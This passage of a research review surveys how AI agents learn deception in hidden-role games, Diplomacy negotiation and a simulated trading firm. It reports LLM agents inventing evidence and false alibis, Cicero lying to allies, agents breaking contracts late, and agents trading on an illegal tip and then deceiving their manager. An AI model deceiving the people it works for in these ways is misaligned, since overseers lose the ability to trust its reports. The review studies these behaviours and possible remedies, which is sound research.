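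The modifications probably helped by giving crewmates something to learn from even when they lost. In the runs that the crew came to dominate, crewmates got better at predicting the other players' roles early in training. By the end, crewmates' predictions were about equally accurate in all three outcomes, presumably because the impostors had improved too. The difference between the two agents is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03 by Fisher's exact test). But the researchers made both modifications at once, so the experiment does not show which one mattered.

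A fast enough impostor can win without hiding anything, so winning is not evidence of deception. Some impostors learned to freeze only isolated crewmates, which is better evidence because it avoids witnesses. In one game that Kopparapu and colleagues describe, the impostor tried and failed to freeze the pink crewmate. The others seemed unsure which of the two had used the beam, and they jailed the pink crewmate. After another failed attack, the impostor voted for its latest target and then switched to a different crewmate, but the others identified the impostor and won. This looks like false accusation, but that is the researchers' interpretation of a single game.

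When crews won by completing the task, crewmates tended to work in pairs, and partners usually cast the same vote. The analysis grouped the two closest crewmates and then the remaining two, which created some appearance of pairing, so the similar votes are better evidence of partnership. In all of these runs, the agents trained with the same companions in the same roles, so crewmates could have learned to recognise the habits of one particular impostor, which might not help them against another.

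In *RLupus*, Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi (2021) avoided the problem of one side overpowering the other by training only the villagers in their version of Werewolf. The villagers learned to vote out werewolves that followed fixed rules. In nine-player games, they won 4.4% of the time without communication and 19% when each player could send a one-bit signal. They won 40% of the time when the werewolves targeted villagers who had voted against them, because that habit revealed who the werewolves were. The researchers didn't train the werewolves because doing so would have made the environment less stationary and made it harder to study how communication emerges. The results show that villagers can invent useful signals, but the study didn't test whether those signals would still work against werewolves that learn to imitate them.

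### Deduction and concealment in Avalon

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepRole, an agent that plays five-player Avalon. Three players belong to the resistance and two are spies, who know each other. In each round, a player proposes a team of two or three for a mission, and everyone votes on the proposal. Resistance members on the team must support the mission, while a spy can secretly sabotage it. The resistance wins after three successful missions unless the spies can then identify Merlin, a resistance member who knows everyone's role.

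DeepRole combines counterfactual regret minimisation, a method used in poker, with neural networks that estimate how likely each side is to win from a given position. It trained only against itself, with no human games and no reward for deceiving. It tracks the probability of each of the 60 possible role assignments and updates these probabilities according to how likely each player's choices would be under each assignment.

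It also rules out role assignments that contradict what has happened. Suppose two players go on a mission and it fails. Before the mission, an onlooker would give each of them a 40% chance of being a spy. Of the ten possible pairs of spies, three include neither player, and the failure eliminates those three. If the other seven remain equally likely, each player's chance of being a spy rises to 57%. Without this step, the algorithm could still give some probability to both players being loyal, because it calculates the likelihood of each player's actions separately. Versions without the step played worse.

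Serrino and colleagues tested DeepRole on a website for Avalon players. They compared how often a fifth player won in games with four DeepRole agents and in games with four humans.

| Fifth player | With four DeepRole agents | With four humans |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRole, all roles | 46.9 ± 0.6 | 60.0 ± 5.5 |
| Human, all roles | 38.8 ± 1.3 | 48.1 ± 1.2 |
| DeepRole as a spy | 65.6 ± 0.9 | 67.4 ± 7.1 |
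| Human as a spy | 57.8 ± 2.0 | 59.7 ± 1.9 |
| DeepRole in the resistance | 34.4 ± 0.7 | 51.4 ± 8.2 |
| Human in the resistance | 25.6 ± 1.5 | 40.3 ± 1.5 |

*Percentage of games won by the fifth player, from Serrino and colleagues, with standard errors.*

When the other players were DeepRole agents, DeepRole clearly did better than a human in either kind of role. It also did better overall when the other players were human, but it played only 80 of those games, too few to establish an advantage as a spy or in the resistance separately. The humans knew which players were programs and could chat with one another, whereas DeepRole neither sent nor read messages. In games with four humans, when DeepRole was in the resistance and three missions failed, this was often because it had not worked out who the spies were.

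DeepRole also learned to conceal knowledge on the honest side. In one recorded game, it played Merlin and kept rejecting teams that clearly contained no spies, apparently to seem ignorant, which annoyed a human teammate in the resistance. In another game, a human Merlin openly proposed such teams, and DeepRole, playing for the spies, identified Merlin and won. These are selected games with human commentary, so they show that DeepRole could play this way but not how often it did.

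Later theoretical work supports Merlin's caution. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calculates exactly how often the resistance can win if its members can exchange private messages and both sides play optimally. The resistance could always win if everyone knew the teams. When the teams are hidden, it can win 30% of five-player games without Merlin and two-thirds with Merlin.

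The spies can guess Merlin at random and be right one time in three, so the resistance cannot win more than two-thirds of games. To reach that limit, it must win the missions almost every time without giving the spies any clue about which member is Merlin, so its best strategy depends on concealment as much as the spies' does.

When five DeepRole agents played each other, the resistance won only about a third of games. This result is not directly comparable with those for the optimal strategies, which rely on private messages and may require cryptographic protocols, because DeepRole agents could communicate only through their moves. Carminati and colleagues also assume that the spies know the resistance's strategy. Otherwise, resistance members could agree on a secret password and identify one another immediately. Agents that always train together might develop a similar code, and they would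 then seem better at detecting infiltrators than they would be against a newcomer who had learned it.

### Rewarded and emergent deception

The bonus for deception in Rescue the General tests whether an agent can learn to mislead others and whether this helps it win. It provides little evidence about whether an agent would deceive without the bonus. DeepRole's Merlin and the bluffs of DeepNash and Solly are better evidence on that point, since the developers of these agents rewarded only the results of the game.

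Unrewarded deception is harder to identify, because researchers have to infer it from behaviour. Aitchison and colleagues calculated the deception bonus for every player, including those who never received it, and found that green had become deceptive. But the calculation measures only whether an action should lower an observer's belief in the player's true role. The working definition of deception also requires that the player benefit, and they did not test whether green benefited from these actions.

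Some rewards encourage deception indirectly. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for correctly predicting one another's beliefs. In their game, a team tries to stay close to a target landmark without revealing to an adversary which of two landmarks it is. Even without the extra reward, each team member moved to a different landmark, which makes the target harder to identify. With it, they sometimes also swapped landmarks. Their average return was 2.76, compared with 2.21 for agents that predicted only facts about the game, and the adversary's return fell from −15.17 to −17.78. When the adversary received the reward instead, it moved to a landmark more decisively and its return rose to −14.01. The researchers describe these results as preliminary, and they come from one simple game with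 five runs per condition.

The timing of deception's benefit may explain why it emerged in some games but not for the unrewarded red agent. In the one-bet poker game, a successful bluff wins the pot immediately. In Rescue the General, acting like a lumberjack helps red only if blue spares it and it then finds and shoots the general before the rescue. An agent that is still bad at the later steps is unlikely to learn that the first one was useful. DeepRole can evaluate a deceptive move by looking ahead, so it does not have to discover the whole sequence by trial and error.

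Aitchison and colleagues consider two explanations for why red did not deceive without the bonus: deception may be less valuable in their game than they expected, or an effective deceptive strategy may be hard to learn. Red scored higher with the bonus, which favours the second explanation, because a bonus for useless behaviour would more likely have distracted red from winning. However, the bonus also gave red frequent feedback, while the game rewarded it only at the end, and this difference alone could have changed how well red learned. It would help to train a third group in which red received an equally frequent bonus for something unrelated to deception, to separate these effects.

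## Hidden-role games played in language

Werewolf is played mostly through conversation, whereas the soldiers in Rescue the General could not talk and DeepRole played Avalon without reading or writing messages. A few werewolves secretly kill a player each night, and by day the survivors discuss whom they suspect and vote to eliminate someone. Among the villagers, the Seer can check one player's role each night and the Doctor can protect one player. Any player can claim to be the Seer and invent results.

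Language models can play such games, but they learn under different conditions from the agents described so far. There are too many possible statements to list, so methods that store a value or a regret for each action do not apply directly. The models' training text also includes a great deal about lying, so they can bluff in their first game, whereas red in Rescue the General had to discover deception by trial and error. If the only reward is for winning, the result at the end of a long discussion is the only feedback on everything a player said.

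A model that can describe good play may still play badly. In *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play rock-paper-scissors 100 times. It correctly explained each time that the best strategy is to choose at random, but it chose rock too often. In Werewolf, a prompted agent, given instructions but no training in the game, favoured killing Player 0 on the first night. A Doctor who noticed this could have protected that player every time.

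### Choosing and refining lies

To correct such habits, Xu and colleagues added a small policy trained by reinforcement learning. A fixed language model estimates the other players' roles and proposes several different statements or actions, and the policy picks one. The researchers trained the policy against its own earlier versions and against prompted agents with set styles of play. When the language model chose from its own proposals instead, the win rate against the full agent fell from 30% to 23% as the villagers and from 70% to 61% as the werewolves.

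They also recruited 160 people to play. In games with six humans, the agent won 36% of the time on the villagers' side and 67% as a werewolf. When a seventh human took its place, that person won 38% and 66%. The agent learned from reward when to use a lie, but the fixed language model wrote all the lies.

In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) also trained the language model. Their system collects statements from self-play and groups them by meaning, so that "claim to be the Seer" becomes a single action. Counterfactual regret minimisation, the poker method that DeepRole also used, can then solve the simplified game. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to prefer the kinds of statement the solution favoured, then repeated the process with the new model's statements.

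In the first round, the werewolves mostly posed as villagers and sometimes as the Seer or the Doctor, but they sometimes accidentally revealed their role. In later rounds, they stopped making this mistake, invented Seer results, and shifted suspicion from their partners to others. Against the final version, their win rate rose from 54% to 63% and then 73% over three rounds. The villagers' win rate rose from 18% to 27%. The margins of error were around 10 percentage points, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single step.

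### Learning from wins alone

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could learn hidden-role games directly from winning and losing. They trained one player by reinforcement fine-tuning, while fixed, prompted models played the others. The trained player's role varied from game to game, and it received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise.

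The training method, group relative policy optimisation, compares each game's reward R with the average μ of a group of comparable games and divides by their standard deviation σ:

advantage = (R − μ) / σ

If the model wins two games out of eight, μ is 0.25 and σ is 0.43, so each win has an advantage of 1.73 and each loss has an advantage of −0.58. Training then makes everything the model said in the two wins more likely, including any foolish accusations, and everything it said in the losses less likely. If all eight games end the same way, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

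| Game | Average reward | Final reward | Reported peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Hitler | 0.61 | 0.63 | |
| Avalon | 0.25 | 0.39 | |
| Werewolf | | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| One Night Werewolf | 0.52 | Near its starting value | |
| Spyfall | 0.40 | 0.50 | |
| Deception: Murder in Hong Kong | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

*Approximate rewards during training for winning alone, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewarding agents only for winning does not reliably teach them these games. They consider Secret Hitler, where players elect governments and pass policies, the clearest success. But the final reward in that game was hardly above the average, so these two figures show little learning. In Avalon, the reward improved from 0.23 to 0.39.

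The collapse in Werewolf may have been less dramatic than it looks. The rewards of 0.88 and 0.38 match 7 and 3 wins in 8 games. If each training step averaged only eight games, a player with a constant 50% chance of winning would score 0.88 or more about once in 28 steps. The run still shows no sign of lasting improvement, but the model may never have learned a winning strategy in the first place.

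When the researchers kept the trained player in one Avalon role, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. The Assassin is the spy who can win at the end by identifying Merlin, so its reward depends heavily on one guess. The reward for winning taught it to give short, agreeable replies during the missions, read the other players, and focus on that guess.

### Rewarding correct suspicions

The researchers then rewarded the models for inferring roles correctly. Each model received part of a game's transcript and had to identify which side each Avalon player was on, or which Werewolf players were the werewolves.

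| Model | Avalon, early | Avalon, late | Werewolf, early | Werewolf, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Incomplete | Incomplete | 0.29 | 0.38 |

*Accuracy at identifying hidden roles early and late in training, from Zhang and colleagues.*

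Every completed run improved. The reward now depended on the model's own answer, whereas the result of a full game also depends on the other players. The starting accuracies in Avalon are unimpressive, because calling everyone loyal in a five-player game with two spies would score 0.60.

The paper marks DeepSeek-7B's Avalon curve as a placeholder until a stable run finishes. In earlier runs, the reward led to a trade-off between spotting evil players and correctly identifying good ones. The paper also lists Llama-3.1-8B among its models but reports results for DeepSeek-7B instead.

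In one run with Qwen2.5-7B, the untrained model's accuracy in Avalon fell as evidence accumulated, from 0.58 at the first mission to 0.48 at the second and 0.41 at the third. After training, its accuracy at those missions was 0.71, 0.85 and 0.80. Werewolf showed the same reversal over three days of discussion. These results suggest that the longer record of claims and votes confused the model before training, and that the model learned to use that record.

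Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had already found a similar benefit in full games. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to play a version of Among Us on a small grid of rooms. Four crewmates complete tasks while one impostor tries to kill them. When a crewmate reports a body, each player speaks twice and then everyone votes.

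Before the discussion and between messages, the program asks each crewmate whom it would vote for. During training, the crewmate receives a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it assigns to the real impostor, so it learns to interpret what it has seen and heard. A crewmate trained only on the game's own rewards did much better than the untrained model, but it voted for the other players with equal probability. Even a crewmate that could already identify impostors soon lost that ability when trained only on those rewards. Adding the penalty greatly raised the crewmate's win rate.

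### Rewarding influence

Sarkar and colleagues also rewarded messages for their effect on listeners. The speaker's reward is the change, after each message, in the sum of the probabilities that all living crewmates give the real impostor. If three crewmates move from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, the sum rises from 0.9 to 1.5 and the speaker receives 0.6. The sign is reversed for an impostor, so it is rewarded for making the crew less sure of its guilt. The calculation uses the listeners' actual probabilities, whereas red's bonus in Rescue the General was calculated by assuming that observers reasoned by Bayes' rule.

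Crewmates with both additions won twice as often as those trained only on the game's rewards, but the reward for speaking contributed relatively little. Crewmates that had learned to listen were already sharing their suspicions. In later rounds, the crewmates still won 51–56% of games against impostors trained to beat them.

The reward for speaking depended on whether listeners suspected the right player, not on whether the message was true. Crewmates often invented evidence against the real impostor. Such a lie makes listeners believe in a sighting that never happened, but it also helps them win. It counts as deception under this report's working definition, but not under one that requires the lie to reduce the listener's reward.

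Impostors learned to copy the crewmates' way of talking and accuse someone else. This sometimes worked because crewmates who had not seen the killing tended to support other players' claims. Untrained impostors also used this tactic when they faced strong crewmates, but less. Sarkar and colleagues attribute this behavior to language models' tendency to imitate preceding text, so training seems to have strengthened something the model already did.

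Zhang and colleagues trained a deceiver more directly. In One Night Werewolf, which has a single round of discussion and voting, the Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf wins. The trained Minion chose a player other than the werewolf and earned reward when others voted for that player instead of the werewolf. In a separate task, they trained an Avalon player to get a proposed team approved or rejected. The other players voted, read the trained player's message and voted again.

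| Model | Votes for the Minion's target | Wins for the werewolf's team | Avalon votes with the desired result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +11.8 | +16.5 | +21.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +3.2 | +6.1 | +12.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | +2.1 | +4.1 | +10.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | +5.8 | +5.8 | +18.1 |
| DeepSeek-7B | +28.7 | +48.0 | +16.3 |

*Changes between the first and last 20 training steps, from Zhang and colleagues. The paper gives them as percentages, apparently meaning percentage points.*

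The Minion's success meets the working definition of deception, because other players vote as though an innocent player were the werewolf and the Minion's team gains. Success in the Avalon task need not involve deception, since a player can win support for a team with honest arguments. The researchers measured how votes changed but did not establish whether the cause was evidence, confidence, repetition or some quirk of the listening models.

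The size of the effect varied greatly between models, and even between runs of the same model. Across four runs with Qwen2.5-7B, the increase in the share of votes for the Minion's target ranged from 7.0 to 26.3. The listeners were fixed, so they could not learn that the Minion was misleading them.

### Training a whole side

Influence can hurt a team when its members suspect the wrong people. Zhang and colleagues first tested this using prompts alone, with models playing the villagers' side in Werewolf. Qwen3-4B won 21% of games with no special instructions. It won 12% when told to plan its influence on others, 30% when told to track their likely roles, and 34% when told to do both. All five models did better with both instructions than with neither, by 3 to 13 percentage points.

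The combined training method puts one model in charge of every player on a side. Each player sees only its own private information, but all of them contribute to the same model's training. The reward is a weighted sum:

R = λ₁ × reading + λ₂ × influence + λ₃ × useful game events − penalties

The penalties discourage giving invalid answers and illegally disclosing private information. The reward does not include winning because winning gave an unstable signal in early runs. Win rates still rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from 10% to at least 95% in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to 65–75% in Avalon.

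The win rate overlaps with the reward, although Zhang and colleagues treat it as an independent test. The useful events include voting out an opponent, and the villagers win by voting out all the werewolves.

Teammates that share one model may also recognise each other by their habits. In an extreme case, Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates together, and the crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out whoever spoke. This won nearly every game at first but would fail against an impostor that knew the strategy. The researchers prevented it by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed. Zhang and colleagues' trained villagers also beat werewolves played by unfamiliar models, but every villager was a copy of the same model, so they could have identified the werewolves by their style. Adding a different model to the villagers' side would test this.

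In a blind comparison of nine-player games, raters gave the trained villagers an average of 2.52 out of 5 for overall value, compared with 1.43 for the untrained ones. The difference in how human-like they seemed was small and not statistically significant. A language model seems to have supplied some of the ratings. The paper describes the raters as invited people, but one check excludes games in which Qwen3.7-Plus played the werewolves because that model overlapped with the "scalable evaluator".

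### Prompted impostors in Among Us

Experiments with prompted agents show how language models behave before any training in the game. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger ran 1,100 text games of Among Us with Llama 3.2 playing every role. Of the deceptive statements, 91.2% were equivocation, meaning vague or evasive remarks such as claiming to have been near a room without seeing much. Only 2.2% were outright falsehoods, 0.7% concealed relevant facts, and the rest were unclassifiable.

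Impostors won most games, but the amount of deception did not predict which side won. Deception rose with the number of players voted out, which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as a response to social pressure. But games with more votes also tend to have more discussion, so part of this increase may reflect more opportunities to speak.

Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Lies We Can See*, built a three-dimensional hidden-role game in Minecraft, where agents also see and move. Two impostors faced six crewmates. The researchers prompted the impostors and trained only a crewmate model, which learned by imitation to detect deception. They identified 23 kinds of deception, including pretending to do tasks, stalking a victim, killing out of sight of witnesses and inventing an alibi.

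In 192 games with GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.6-27B, 92% of verbal deceptions were falsification and about 1% were equivocation, according to the published counts. This is almost the reverse of the text experiment. The two experiments used different models, and half of the impostor set-ups in these games included examples of deceptive tactics. The experiments also categorized deception differently. Ahn and colleagues count accusing someone else as falsification, and such accusations were the most common kind of verbal deception. The preference for vagueness in the text games is therefore not a general property of language models.

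Actions correlated more strongly with impostor wins than words did. Across the 192 games, the correlation was 0.43 for killing out of sight, 0.41 for fleeing afterwards, 0.16 for accusing someone else and −0.02 for inventing an alibi. But impostors win mainly by killing, so games with more kills will contain more hidden kills even if hiding them makes no difference. Meetings also decided few games. The crew won 105 times, 98 by finishing its tasks and only 7 by voting out both impostors, so impostors had little to gain from talking their way out of suspicion.

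Pretending to do tasks had almost no correlation with winning in those 192 games, but in a later comparison of models, the three most successful impostors did it 12.6 times per game on average and the three least successful 1.9 times. With only six models, the difference could have other causes, such as general skill, since good impostors also tended to be good crewmates. One of the top three, Kimi-K2.5, relied more on false statements than on faking tasks.

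In the 3D game, impostors that had to rely on their own first-person view killed nobody in ten games, so the researchers gave all agents a text record of where the players were.

The way researchers label deception can affect all such findings. Milkowski and Weninger used Gemini to label statements, and it agreed with human coders on 86% of a sample of 50, while two humans agreed with each other on 73%. *WOLF* (2025), a Werewolf benchmark, relies mainly on models' assessments of their own statements, and warns in its limitations section that asking for these assessments may change how the models behave. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) also has speakers label their own statements. In that experiment, one player's tactics improve without any change to the model's parameters, because after each game a language model writes lessons for the next player in that role to read.

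### Single agents and groups

Hidden-role games require some players to deceive, so they reveal little about whether models would deceive in other settings. *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead used a simulated investment firm. An agent receives an illegal inside tip about a merger, decides whether to trade, reports its reasons to a manager and then answers a direct question about them. The researchers compared a single agent with teams of three. In each team, one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and a third made the decision and wrote the report. The researchers tested seven open-weight models under four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure, without training them for the task. No prompt told the agents to use the tip or hide it.

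| | Single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Gave a deceptive report, if it traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception, if the report was deceptive | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Persistent deception, all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

*Results from Onyame and colleagues.*

The last row is the product of the other three. If teams had differed from single agents only in how often they traded, their rate of persistent deception would still have been 0.682 × 0.908 × 0.965, or about 60%. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes from teams making the illegal trade more often, since single agents that traded lied almost as often as teams did.

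The experiment does not show that discussion itself made the teams behave worse. The first agent's job included passing on relevant private market signals, which may have made the tip seem legitimate to the other two. Giving one agent the same three jobs in turn would help separate the effect of these roles from the effect of working in a group.

Training on general examples of honesty, with none from the trading task, cut persistent deception to 16% for single agents and 30% for teams. Onyame and colleagues then had each model generate its own answers and trained it to match the next-word probabilities of a smaller model trained for honesty. This cut the rates to 6% and 15%. Neither stage used rewards from the trading task, so the models had not simply learned which answers would score well there.

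## Negotiation and broken agreements

The rules of a hidden-role game fix the teams in advance, but in a negotiation among several parties, each party chooses its partners and can drop them later. Much of what the parties tell each other is about what they will do, so a party can make a promise sincerely and later break it. If nobody enforces agreements, a learner can find out whether a partner will keep one only by relying on it.

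Suppose a learner that relies on a promise gains 2 units if the partner keeps it and loses 3 if the partner breaks it. The learner then gains on average only if the partner keeps more than 60% of its promises. It has to estimate this rate for each potential partner, often from only a few dealings.

A record of kept agreements is also weaker evidence of honesty than it appears, because a selfish partner can behave exactly like an honest one for most of a game. Suppose cooperation earns each partner 1 unit of reward per turn, while breaking the agreement earns 5 units at once but ends the cooperation. A selfish partner does better by cooperating when 20 turns are left, but does better by breaking the agreement when 4 are left.

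### Contracts in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. One player's unit can support another's, so two players can take territory that neither could take alone. But each player wins by controlling most of the provinces known as supply centres, and the rules do not oblige anyone to keep a promise.

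In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied agents that exchange formal contracts instead of sentences. They began with agents that had learned to play without communicating, first by imitating human games and then by reinforcement learning. They kept these agents' networks fixed and added negotiation procedures.

In one version, two agents can agree on peace for the next turn, which rules out attacking each other's units or supply centres. An agent simulates the turn with and without the agreement, and proposes peace if this raises its estimated chance of winning. In the other version, a contract specifies every move that both agents will make next turn. The agents look for contracts with a high value of

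(v₁ − d₁)(v₂ − d₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the two agents' chances of winning with the contract, and d₁ and d₂ are their chances without it. Suppose both chances are 10% without a deal. A contract that raises them to 16% and 12% scores 0.06 × 0.02 = 0.0012, while one that raises both to 14% scores 0.0016. The formula favours the balanced deal, which the other side is more likely to accept.

When contracts were binding, agents that negotiated full-move contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that did not negotiate, and agents that negotiated peace contracts won up to 1.56 times as often. Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. A Simple Deviator signs contracts but chooses its moves as if it had not signed them. A Conditional Deviator assumes its partner will comply, and breaks the contract whenever it expects to gain from it. Conditional Deviators won two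 to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

The Simple Deviator meets the working definition of deception even though it does not plan to exploit anyone. Its partners act as though it will keep the contract, and it gains from their mistake.

### Punishing the breakers

Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. Binary Negotiators refuse all further deals with a player that has broken a contract with them. Sanctioning Agents also try to make that player lose. They choose moves that maximise Vᵢ − αVⱼ, where Vᵢ is their own chance of winning, Vⱼ is the breaker's, and α is 1 in the experiments. If one move would leave a Sanctioning Agent with a 20% chance and the breaker with 30%, and another would leave them with 18% and 20%, the agent picks the second, giving up 2 percentage points to lower the breaker's chance by 10.

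Refusing further deals greatly reduced the Conditional Deviators' advantage. Sanctions reduced it further, and when Sanctioning Agents outnumbered deviators, each deviator won much less often than each Sanctioning Agent. Neither defence puts an agent at a disadvantage among agents that keep their contracts, because it takes effect only after a breach.

The researchers then built a Learned Deviator that chooses when to start breaking contracts. It waits until the immediate gain exceeds one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate falls below another. The researchers searched for the pair of thresholds that worked best against six Sanctioning Agents, running more than 40,000 games for each pair.

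| | Peace contracts | Full-move contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the Learned Deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of its deviation | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a deviation | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Its win rate in those games | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Its overall win rate, relative to a Sanctioning Agent's | 1.017 | 1.010 |

*Results from Kramár and colleagues.*

The best deviator therefore kept almost all its promises and broke the rest late in the game, as some human players do. Its overall advantage was tiny. Assuming one winner per game, it won about 14.5% of games with peace contracts, compared with 14.3% for each Sanctioning Agent. The deviator broke contracts when betrayal was especially profitable, so its high win rate in those games does not measure how much the betrayal itself helped.

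The Learned Deviator kept its contracts because breaking them would have brought retaliation, so its honesty might disappear if the others stopped punishing. They would have some reason to stop, because punishing hurts the punisher when many agents break contracts. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium, and they warn that learning agents might gradually become less cooperative. They suggest that reputation systems, or repeated games against the same opponents, could further support cooperation. In their experiments, each agent punished only breaches of its own contracts.

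### Cicero's promises

Formal contracts make every breach obvious, but in ordinary conversation players can disagree about whether anyone made a promise. Cicero, a program that Meta presented in 2022, plays Diplomacy and negotiates with people in English. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

The designers of Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing agent, wanted it to be "largely honest and helpful" to the players it talked with. They trained it on a truthful subset of their data and had it generate messages from its planned moves so that the two would match. One designer wrote that Cicero would never intentionally backstab its allies.

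Park and colleagues dispute this in *AI Deception*, using transcripts of Cicero's games. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend them if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. In another game, Cicero played Austria and broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. When the human playing Russia asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to betray it. After a ten-minute outage, Cicero told a player it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

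A message that matches the sender's current plan can become false when the plan changes. This could explain the broken agreement with Russia, but it does not explain the North Sea promise well, because Cicero had already arranged the attack. Matching messages to planned moves would not prevent the lie about the phone call, which had nothing to do with moves. These cases show that Cicero could mislead its allies, but because Park and colleagues selected them, they do not show how often it did so or how it compared with human players.

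Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, compared Cicero with human players in 24 games of Diplomacy. Each game had two to four humans, who knew they would be playing against a program, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. Cicero won 20 of the games.

To detect broken commitments, the researchers trained a parser to extract promised moves from messages, then compared these with the moves that players ordered. To measure persuasion, they recorded each player's plans before the talks. They counted an attempt as successful if the listener then made a suggested move that it had not planned.

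| Sender and receiver | Messages followed by a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages the receiver thought were lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% | 7.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% | |
| Cicero to human | 0.8% | 10.9% | 14.4% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% | |

*Results from Wongkamjan and colleagues. Only humans rated the messages they received.*

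Cicero broke its commitments to humans about half as often per message as humans broke theirs to each other. But Cicero sent about 205 messages per game, while each human sent about 107. Their rates per game were therefore almost the same, with the published totals working out to 1.3 broken commitments for Cicero and 1.4 for each human.

The detector was also unreliable. In a sample the researchers checked, only 51% of the cases it flagged were real, and it missed 29% of real ones. It cannot recognise a false promise of alliance that mentions no particular move. The results contain no evidence that Cicero broke its word more often than people did, but they do not rule out elaborate deceptions like the one over the North Sea.

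Humans suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, but their suspicions were poor evidence of lying. They marked 45 of their own messages to other humans as lies, and the recipients identified five of these. Random guesses at the same rate would have caught about three. By the end of a game, players could recognise Cicero fairly well, so some may have distrusted it because it was a program. They also lied to it more often, marking 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as lies, compared with 2.0% of those to humans.

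Cicero's messages to other players probably contributed little to its victories. Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. Even the most useful form of communication gained only 0.2 supply centres over sending random messages from old games, a difference within the margin of error. Playing as France instead of Russia gained 2.8. Games between copies may understate the value of talking to people, but Cicero was also only half as successful as humans at persuading humans.

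### Feigned preferences

A negotiator can protect itself by acting on a suspicion before it has proof. In a game described in *Richelieu* (2024), a language-model agent playing Germany doubted England's offer of a joint attack on France. It pretended to accept, left its units in Belgium and offered France a truce. England then attacked Belgium and failed. Software might help with such judgements. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model from Cicero to flag proposals likely to be deceptive.

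Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, show how both deception and suspicion can follow from maximising reward. In their simulation, a buyer walks to either an apple or an orange and eats it, losing 1 unit of reward per step. A seller watches, infers what the buyer likes, and sets a price for each fruit, and the buyer then buys one. The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the distances and the prices.

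Suppose the buyer values the orange at 9.5 and the apple at 0.5, and the orange is 9 steps away and the apple 1. A naive buyer walks to the orange and gains 0.5. The seller infers that the orange is worth at least 9 to this buyer and charges 9, so the buyer gains only another 0.5 by buying one. A strategic buyer eats the apple instead and loses 0.5. The seller sees no sign of a strong preference and charges about 5 for each fruit. The strategic buyer then gains about 4.5 by buying an orange, for a total of about 4, compared with 1 for the naive buyer.

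A seller that anticipates this trick learns nothing when the buyer chooses a very close fruit, so it prices both fruits equally. It still treats the choice of a distant fruit as strong evidence of preference, because few buyers would walk that far to bluff. A buyer that anticipates this suspicion can do little to deceive the seller. The seller's suspicion prevents a wrong conclusion but does not reveal which fruit the buyer prefers.

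These agents received no reward for hiding information, unlike those that Strouse and colleagues trained to conceal their goals. The seller became suspicious because the researchers gave it a deeper model of the buyer, one that included the buyer's model of a simpler seller. It did not learn suspicion from being cheated, since each buyer and seller met only once. Each extra level of modeling makes the calculation much larger, so deep reasoning soon becomes impractical.

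### When suspicion backfires

*(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to repeated interactions. In each of 12 rounds, a sender proposes how to split 1 unit of money with a receiver. If the receiver refuses, neither gets anything.

The simplest strategic sender lowers its offer after an acceptance and raises it after a refusal. A receiver that understands this refuses low offers until they improve. A more sophisticated sender avoids this pressure to raise its offers by imitating a sender that makes random ones. It opens with a fairly high offer, then repeatedly offers as little as the receiver will take. The receiver concludes that refusing won't improve the offers, so it accepts.

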